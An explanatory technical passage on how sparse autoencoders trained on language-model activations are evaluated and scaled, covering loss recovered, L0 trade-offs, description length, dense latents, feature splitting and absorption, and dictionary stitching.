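In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the open model Qwen3-1.7B at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Doubling L0 had only a limited effect on explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to its original ones.

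To measure the effect on predictions, researchers run the language model, replace the activation at one site with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers continue from there. They then compute the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered puts this on a scale:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE(x̂) − CE(x)) / (CE(0) − CE(x))

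CE(x) is the loss with the original activation, CE(x̂) is the loss with the reconstruction, and CE(0) is the loss with the activation set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%.

The weakness is in the denominator. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out nearly everything the model has computed, while setting one MLP's output to zero often does little harm. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses for Gemma-7B, whose normal loss is 2.543. Suppose that an SAE at layer 20 raises the loss by 0.1, wherever in the layer it is inserted:

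| Site at layer 20 | Loss with the site set to zero | Loss recovered if the SAE adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 99.4% |
| MLP output | 2.688 | 31% |
| Attention output | 2.573 | −233% |

The same damage looks negligible in the first row and severe in the last. The score can also exceed 100%, as it did at one attention site in layer 27, where replacing the activations with their mean lowered the loss on text that differed from Gemma's own training data.

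One remedy is to use the mean activation as the baseline instead of zero. Another is to report the raw increase in loss, often called delta LM loss, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did in later work. All three versions give the same ranking for SAEs at a single site, so the choice matters mostly when comparing sites or judging how good a score is in absolute terms.

A high loss-recovered score can be misleading. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The compute comparison seems less misleading, although it requires a scaling curve for the model.

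### The trade-off curve

Activating more latents generally improves the reconstruction, so a single reconstruction score is weak evidence of a design's quality. An SAE with an L0 of 100 will usually reconstruct activations better than one with an L0 of 50, even if its dictionary is no better. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each design at different sparsity levels, plot reconstruction against L0, and compare the curves at equal L0.

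Comparisons between SAEs also have to hold other factors equal, such as compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents to offset the extra compute that Gated SAEs need.

SAE designs need to be compared at more than one value of L0, because their ranking can depend on it. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. On Gemma 2 2B, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered below an L0 of about 100, with BatchTopK best and the original ReLU design worst. Between 100 and 500, most of them performed about equally well. They recommend testing new methods at several L0 values between 20 and 200, partly because many scores meant to measure other things also change with L0.

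A dictionary can score perfectly on even a careful sparsity-reconstruction curve without finding any structure. If it had a separate latent for every possible activation, it would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. Gao and colleagues raise this case and add that comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes is unfair, since a larger dictionary can reach a low error more easily. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". Matryoshka SAEs did worse on it than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but better on several tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts.

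### Why equal L0 is not equal simplicity

The imaginary dictionary scores well because L0 ignores the cost of saying which latents are active. Picking out one latent from *n* takes log₂ n bits, and this grows with the dictionary. Take two dictionaries with an L0 of 64:

| Latents | Mean density | Bits to name 64 latents | Total with 7 bits per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.39% | 64 × 14 = 896 | 1,344 |
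| 65,536 | 0.098% | 64 × 16 = 1,024 | 1,472 |

The larger dictionary needs 128 more bits per token. To match the smaller dictionary's 1,344 bits, it would need an L0 of about 58. A code that ignores the order of the latents saves about 296 bits for each dictionary, so the 128-bit difference stays the same.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to choose SAEs by this kind of count. They imagine sending activations to a friend in two parts: the active latents and their strengths for each token, and the decoder that turns these back into activations. The friend needs the decoder only once, so its cost per token becomes negligible over a large dataset. With *B* bits for each strength, the description length per token is at most roughly

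L0 × (B + log₂ n)

For a published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

The paper's third case is a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token input. The paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits, which appears to be a mistake. That number is 7 × 1,999, but the formula adds the two terms, which gives about 2,006. With this correction, the SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE somewhat, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance while the other two are treated as exact.

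In practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix a tolerance for the error and train SAEs of various sizes and sparsities that meet it. They then round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows and pick the SAE with the shortest description. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Wide dictionaries with a low L0 had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrow ones with a high L0 had latents for small fragments. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes. Strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit, but it's hard to know what the equivalent would be for a language model.

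Description length can also give a different answer from L0 about whether a combination of concepts should have its own latent. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The two reconstruct activations equally well, but the second always has the lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both concepts are present.

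If each latent is treated as an on-off signal with density *p*, encoding it takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per token. If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. The two-latent dictionary then takes 2H(0.10) = 0.938 bits, and the three-latent one takes 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954, so the three-latent dictionary has a lower L0 but a longer description length. If A and B occur together on 9% of tokens, the three-latent dictionary takes only 0.598 bits and is better on both measures.

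### Later work on description length

The method lets researchers compare dictionaries that measure sparsity in different units. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies dictionaries built from small blocks of directions, so that a concept can occupy a plane or a three-dimensional space. An active block isn't equivalent to an active latent, so comparing the two kinds of dictionary at equal L0 would be meaningless. The paper instead counts all the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including those for the remaining error and the dictionary itself. On DINOv3, a vision model, block dictionaries needed fewer bits than ordinary SAEs at every size and sparsity tested. The best blocks had two to four dimensions.

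A more troubling result concerns the link between short descriptions and interpretable ones. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, take L0 as the length of the description and the squared error as its inaccuracy, and add polysemanticity as a third quantity. If c is the cosine similarity between latents and true concepts, they define it as

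P = average over latents *i* of (1 − maxₗ cᵢₗ²)

P is zero when every latent points along a single concept. In a simplified setting, with perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent, the team proves that any dictionary with P = 0 satisfies

L0 + error = average number of concepts present

If three concepts are present on average and the dictionary represents two of them, the error is 1. A dictionary can do better by mixing concepts. When two concepts always occur together, one latent for the pair reconstructs both without error at an L0 of 1, while separate latents need an L0 of 2.

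So an SAE that is optimal for compression can be polysemantic, and its incentive to combine concepts comes from how often they occur together in the data. The proof of the exact equation depends on strong assumptions, which Mencattini and colleagues describe as simplifications, not claims about real activations. They saw the same pattern in SAEs trained on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where less polysemantic dictionaries had larger errors at a given L0. The example with A and B similarly shows that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the shorter description has a latent for the combination, whether or not the model represents the combination that way.

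### Which L0 is right?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with any other value learns the wrong latents. A trade-off curve, by contrast, leaves the choice of L0 to preference. They point out that description length can't identify the correct L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because the method requires SAEs with nearly equal error, and changing L0 at a fixed size changes the error.

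The researchers first used synthetic activations made from five perpendicular features, with two present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It drifted away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the correlated one. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component. In a language model, this might mean a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter".

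An example with two features shows why training does this. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be active per token. If the latent points along feature 1, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses feature 2 in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4 over all tokens. If it points along a 60:40 mixture of the two features, the error is 0.308 on the first group and 0.077 on the second, which lowers the average to 0.154. With a second latent available, but still only one active per token, the SAE could use one for feature 1 and one for the pair and have no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, under similar conditions, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some tokens have more active features than the SAE may use.

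Their main synthetic test has 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. They trained SAEs at 5, 11 and 18:

- At 11, the SAE learned the true features.
- At 5, every latent was a mixture. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0.
- At 18, many latents were correct, but others mixed features.

The error figures are more direct evidence against the trade-off curve than the imaginary infinite dictionary is. A researcher who had the correct dictionary and plotted it at an L0 of 5 would reject it in favour of the wrong one. Setting L0 too low is also harder to correct than setting it too high. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right latents, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

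Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so the paper proposes an indirect sign. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions should resemble one another. The proposed score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c = average over pairs *i* < *j* of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

In the synthetic tests, the score was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a few latents can identify a labelled concept, peaked near the same L0. Most of the published SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

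The synthetic result is convincing for the kind of data it assumes, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. On one Gemma layer, the score was nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could use it to rule out very low values but not to identify a best one, as they acknowledge. They tested only a few layers and assumed every feature is a single direction. The agreement with sparse probing is useful because it doesn't depend on the similarity score, but it could partly reflect the choice of probing tasks.

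Other tests favour different values of L0. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helps people interpret latents, while two tests of how well latents separate concepts favoured values above 400. They conclude that no single L0 is best for everything and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns but, up to a point, improved their match to labelled concepts. The argument for a correct L0 could still hold, because a latent that mixes two concepts may still be easy to describe from its strongest examples, so ease of description may be the wrong test.

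An older experiment also provides evidence against very sparse training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoder with a stronger search for the best latents. Even when the search could use only 10 latents per token, dictionaries from standard SAEs trained at an L0 of about 100 reconstructed activations better than ones trained at about 10. If mixing features were the only problem, the dictionary trained at 10 should have reconstructed activations better with 10 latents, so the L1 penalty may have damaged it in some other way.

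A layer may not have a single correct L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. A larger dictionary should therefore have a higher L0. In Gemma, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0 values, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. On the synthetic data, they also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. An automatic search for L0 during training also worked well on this data, but it needed a lot of tuning on real models.

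*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) avoids choosing a single sparsity level by training one SAE to reconstruct activations with any number of latents up to a maximum, such as from 1 to 128. The SAE produced accurate reconstructions even with one latent. If the argument about mixing is right, though, this accuracy is a reason for suspicion, because mixing improves reconstruction most when only one latent is used.

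### Latents that fire on many tokens

A sparse dictionary usually contains some latents that aren't sparse. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and some fire on as many as half. Dense latents have a large effect on L0. In the dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 64, one latent with a density of 30% contributes as much to L0 as about 307 latents of average density.

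Researchers often treated dense latents as a fault because the examples that activate them seemed to have nothing in common. Dense latents may also make an SAE design look better than it is on the trade-off curve between sparsity and reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs have more of them than Gated SAEs, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought it plausible that removing them would move JumpReLU's curve back towards the Gated one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, add that the usual interpretability score averages over latents drawn at random, so a few dense, uninterpretable ones barely affect it, however often they fire. They tried weighting each latent's score by its firing frequency instead.

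Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training process or from the activations themselves. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all of its dense latents' directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, as a control, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't eliminate dense latents.

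Most dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions around a midpoint, and one of the two will be active on most tokens. This kind of density seems to result partly from using an SAE, which is designed for features that are usually absent, to represent a continuous quantity.

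The team could say what some of the pairs track:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. A model needs this on every token, for instance to predict a full stop.
- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.
- One pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. Removing its direction made the predictions more confident.

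Other dense latents are harder to interpret. Some in the middle layers seem to stand for whatever topic is current, so their meaning changes from one text to the next. For one such pair, the researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model which of the two the new text resembled. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 71% when given examples from other texts. A fixed description of such a latent would fail, even though the latent affects what the model writes. Many other dense latents write to the part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on predictions, and removing some of those did almost nothing.

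The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature the model uses. The individual cases suggest that the model uses some of them but may not use others. Deleting all dense latents to improve a histogram would remove real information.

### Compression and the model's own parts

An SAE that scores well on these measures compresses activations well. It can rebuild most of an activation from a small number of latents, and the rebuilt version retains much of what later layers use. An arbitrary set of numbers would not compress this way.

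Good scores on these measures don't show that the latents are the parts the model itself works with. Explained variance and loss recovered depend only on the reconstruction x̂, so they are the same for any two dictionaries that produce the same x̂ from different parts, such as the two-latent and three-latent dictionaries for A and B. L0 and description length do differ between those two, but only because they depend on how often the latents occur in text, which would be the same whichever version the model's later layers used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on synthetic data, SAEs could reconstruct activations well and still recover the known features poorly.

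Loss recovered comes closest to testing the model's computation, because measuring it requires changing an activation and observing the output. But it replaces the whole activation. To find out whether the model uses a particular latent, researchers have to change that latent alone and check whether the output changes as the latent's description predicts.

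## Counting features as the dictionary grows

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain many latents that are no use for interpretation. Some never fire, some fire but make no sense, and some largely repeat others. The yield is the number that remain:

yield = dictionary size × share alive × share interpretable × share distinct

Each share is calculated only from the latents that passed the previous test, so the interpretable share is the fraction of live latents that are interpretable. People or language models usually judge interpretability from the text on which a latent fires. Distinctness has no agreed test and is the hardest factor to measure.

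An invented example shows how the factors combine:

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share alive | 90% | 50% |
| Share interpretable | 70% | 70% |
| Share distinct | 80% | 40% |
| Yield | 50,400 | 140,000 |

Increasing the dictionary from 100,000 to 1 million latents multiplies the number of useful latents by only 2.8. About half the latents in the smaller dictionary are useful, but the extra 900,000 add only 89,600 useful ones, or about one in ten. Rating a random sample of live latents from each dictionary would not reveal this difference, because 70% of live latents are interpretable in both.

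### From 512 latents to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model in 2023 partly because it probably had fewer features than a large model, so a dictionary that took little compute to train might cover them. Their dictionaries had up to 131,072 latents, but they did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on GPT-4 the same year. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

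| Model | Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The GPT-4 dictionary was half the size of the largest Claude dictionary but had more live latents. The two language models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that the share of dead latents depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary.

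### How latents die and come back

A latent dies when training moves its encoder row or its bias so far that it no longer fires on any activation. Suppose the dot product of a latent's encoder row with the activations never exceeds 3. With a bias of −2.9, the latent fires on a few tokens, but if a training step lowers the bias to −3.1, it fires on none. It then gets no gradient from the main loss, so it stays dead.

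Bricken and colleagues used resampling to revive dead latents, which are latents that have not fired for many training steps. They periodically reset the encoder weights of these latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss that works continuously during training.

The share of latents counted as dead also depends on the sample size. A latent that fires at random on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and it would then count as dead even though it works. This matters mainly for very large dictionaries, which may have many latents this rare.

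### Scaling laws

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary means fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations of the two. With the best combination for each amount of compute, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

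They used this analysis to decide how long to train the dictionary with 34 million latents, but 65% of those latents were dead by the end of training. This could happen because the analysis minimised the training loss, which doesn't measure how many latents are live. The team had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but had "little confidence" that the loss was the best measure to optimise.

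Gao and colleagues fitted a similar law for GPT-4. If C is the compute spent on the autoencoder, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4, the normalised squared error is about

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

Ten times the compute lowers the second term by about 18% and leaves the 0.09 unchanged.

They also trained dictionaries until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as n^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. A dictionary with ten times the latents therefore needed about 4.5 times the tokens and 45 times the compute. If the number of latents active per token stayed fixed, each latent would fire on fewer than half as many training tokens as in the smaller dictionary. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the amount of data each latent learns from would approach zero.

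A third law includes the number of active latents, *k*:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, increasing the number of latents from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers the predicted error from 0.53 to 0.43. Because the second term doesn't contain *n*, it stays at 0.20 however large the dictionary is. Gao and colleagues had not expected this error floor. They suggest activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that latents fit badly. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

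### Quality against size

These laws describe reconstruction. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the latents themselves improved with dictionary size, using three measures on GPT-2 small:

- For probe loss, they took 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. They fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and kept the best latent for each task.
- For explainability, an automatic procedure described each latent by short token patterns with wildcards. They then checked how well the patterns predicted when the latent fired.
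- For ablation sparsity, they switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's scores for possible next tokens. The effective share of scores affected was 10–14%, against 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

All three measures generally improved with more latents. The probe result is the weakest evidence, because a larger dictionary has more candidates to pick the best from. None of the measures penalises repetition, so duplicating every latent would barely change a dictionary's scores, even though it would halve the share of distinct latents.

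The token patterns also left most of the dictionary's performance unexplained. When the researchers replaced the real latent strengths with ones predicted from the patterns, GPT-2 with the best dictionary predicted tokens better than a model that uses only the previous token, but much worse than with the real strengths. They also reported that many randomly sampled activations, especially from GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

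### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues instead started with a list of concepts and looked for each one in the dictionary. They gave Claude a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any description. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists in general would not count as a latent for Feynman.

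Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The team tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) to find out what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often that word appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common elements almost always had a latent, while elements that rarely or never appeared in the text did not.

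In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the three dictionaries, that is a little under one word in 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million. The three curves nearly coincided when the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents. A dictionary should therefore need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data would also have to grow in proportion to the number of live latents.

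Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link with Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. If a dictionary learned the *n* most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/*n*, as in the three dictionaries.

This is good evidence that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, and it gives a rough way to predict which concepts a dictionary of a given size will miss. But concepts with one-word names are probably the easiest to isolate. A concept without its own latent may also still be present in the reconstruction, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. And the test only checks whether each concept has at least one latent, so it doesn't measure how many others represent the same concept.

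### Splitting

Many of the extra latents in a larger dictionary are narrower versions of latents in a smaller one, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary with 512 latents that had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters in base64 strings, another on digits, and the third on strings that encode ordinary text. Distinguishing letters from digits helps the model predict the next token. Two digits in a row would usually form one token, so a token with a single digit is probably not followed by another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent did less to raise the probability of another digit.

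A split like this one shows something about the model that can't be seen from the broader latent. Other splits are harder to value. One of the team's larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The yield therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know, because that determines whether these count as one distinct latent or eleven.

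Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarises each cluster. On this view, finding the right size matters less, because dictionaries of every size describe the same structure at different resolutions. But they also noticed that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, which doesn't fit a simple tree of finer and finer categories.

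### Absorption

A more specific latent can also damage the general one. In the earlier example, the latent for female names stopped firing on "Lily" because "Lily" had its own latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and measured how common it is.

The researchers first produced the effect deliberately, using artificial activations with four perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then allowed the second feature to occur only when the first was present. The first latent no longer fired when the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features.

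Like a limit on L0, the L1 penalty favors using one latent for two features that occur together. When both features are present, separate latents have a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single latent along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, about 1.41.

For a test on real models, the team used a spelling task because its correct answers are always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word, recorded the activation at that word, and trained a probe for each letter. They then looked for matching latents in the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a large set published by Google DeepMind. No SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents usually fired only on the right words but missed many of them. At high L0, they missed fewer but also fired on wrong ones.

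One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. But it did not fire on "short", although the S probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

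Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's spelling of the word far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the S direction from the latent before switching it off, the effect was no longer significant. So the model used the latent's information about S, though a person who read only the latent's strongest examples would probably never suspect that it carried any.

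The researchers had to separate this failure from ordinary splitting, which they don't consider a problem in itself. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words that start with "L" and with "l", and both were easy to identify. They counted a letter as split if adding another latent to a probe raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then counted an absorption when three conditions held:

- All the main latents for the letter failed to fire on a word that the probe classified correctly.
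- Switching off one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling.
- That latent's direction partly matched the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe identified correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in wider and in sparser SAEs. Absorption appeared in every SAE the team tested, including ReLU and TopK designs on other models. The rate probably understates the problem, since it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires too weakly. It also can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *Tree SAE* and other later work still use the first-letter test, which has clear labels but covers only one kind of hierarchy.

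Yield doesn't reflect this damage, because the "starts with S" latent is live, easy to describe and distinct from the others, so it counts in full. There may also be many equally good ways to absorb the same feature. The research group EleutherAI suggests this as one reason why separate training runs learn different latents.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

When a dictionary doubles in size, some of the new latents add information and others represent information the smaller dictionary already captured. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, distinguished the two kinds by moving latents from one SAE to another. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

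If the smaller SAE lacks some information, adding a latent that carries it should lower the error. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, adding the latent counts it twice and should raise the error. Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents of the second SAE to the first, one at a time. They also calculated each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the first SAE, and used a threshold of 0.7 to call it novel or similar:

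| | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Similar (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. They made up 43% of the larger SAE's latents in this pair, and the researchers estimated that the typical share is about 35%.

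The threshold of 0.7 works well for novel latents, 96% of which lowered the error. It is less reliable for similar latents, because about a third of them also lowered the error and so seem to have added something. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that they chose the threshold somewhat arbitrarily.

They also built a combined dictionary by starting with the smallest SAE and going through the larger ones in order, adding only latents whose similarity to every latent already included was below 0.7. The combined dictionary kept about 40,000 (41%) of the 97,536 latents in the first seven SAEs. This is one of the few direct counts of distinct latents across dictionary sizes, but it could be too high because the procedure didn't compare latents from the same SAE.

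With a retrained decoder, the combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than the SAE with 98,304 latents, but much of that advantage came from the combined dictionary's higher L0. An earlier version of it with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

### No canonical size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used stitching to test whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature breaks down into smaller ones.

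The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. A larger dictionary might fix that, but the team argues that it also introduces latents that represent combinations of existing features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe any coloured shape with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and needs only one at a time. Training favours the second dictionary because it is sparser, although its three additional latents correspond to no new feature. With ten colours and ten shapes, giving each combination its own latent would increase the dictionary from 20 latents to 100.

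To look for such combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

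The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. As a check on the meanings, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick that latent's own description from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a smaller SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

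This is strong evidence that many latents in a large dictionary share parts with one another, and that a smaller dictionary often has those parts as separate latents. It is weaker evidence about what the parts are. The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The breakdown also doesn't show that the model itself builds "Einstein" from these pieces. Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models and no dictionaries with millions of latents. They recommend trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task, which seems sensible as long as no better criterion exists.

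Combinations also cause problems for the simplest test of distinctness. *Tree SAE* (2026) averages each latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent in the same dictionary, and treats a high average as a sign that several latents represent the same information. Suppose the colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of equal length. "Blue square" and "blue circle" then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.7, all nine combinations would count as distinct, even though the model has only six features. The right threshold also seems to vary between models, since Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.

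### Features that take up many latents

So far, we have treated each feature as a single direction. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface in several dimensions, such as the circle that some researchers have found for the days of the week. When discussing their stitching results, Bussmann and Leask reported that a single latent for the days of the week in their smallest GPT-2 SAE split into latents for individual days in the SAE with 49,152 latents. The original latent pointed close to the average of the new ones. Unlike the seven days, a continuous curve has no natural number of pieces, so larger SAEs could keep splitting it.

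Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether feature manifolds could use up most of a large dictionary. They trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle. An SAE might therefore keep dividing a common manifold into smaller pieces instead of learning rarer features.

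Their model treats training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* occurs with frequency pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, training minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where L(n) is the loss on a feature that has *n* latents. A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent. If all features are like this, the best solution gives one latent to each of the *N* most common features, and every extra latent finds a new one.

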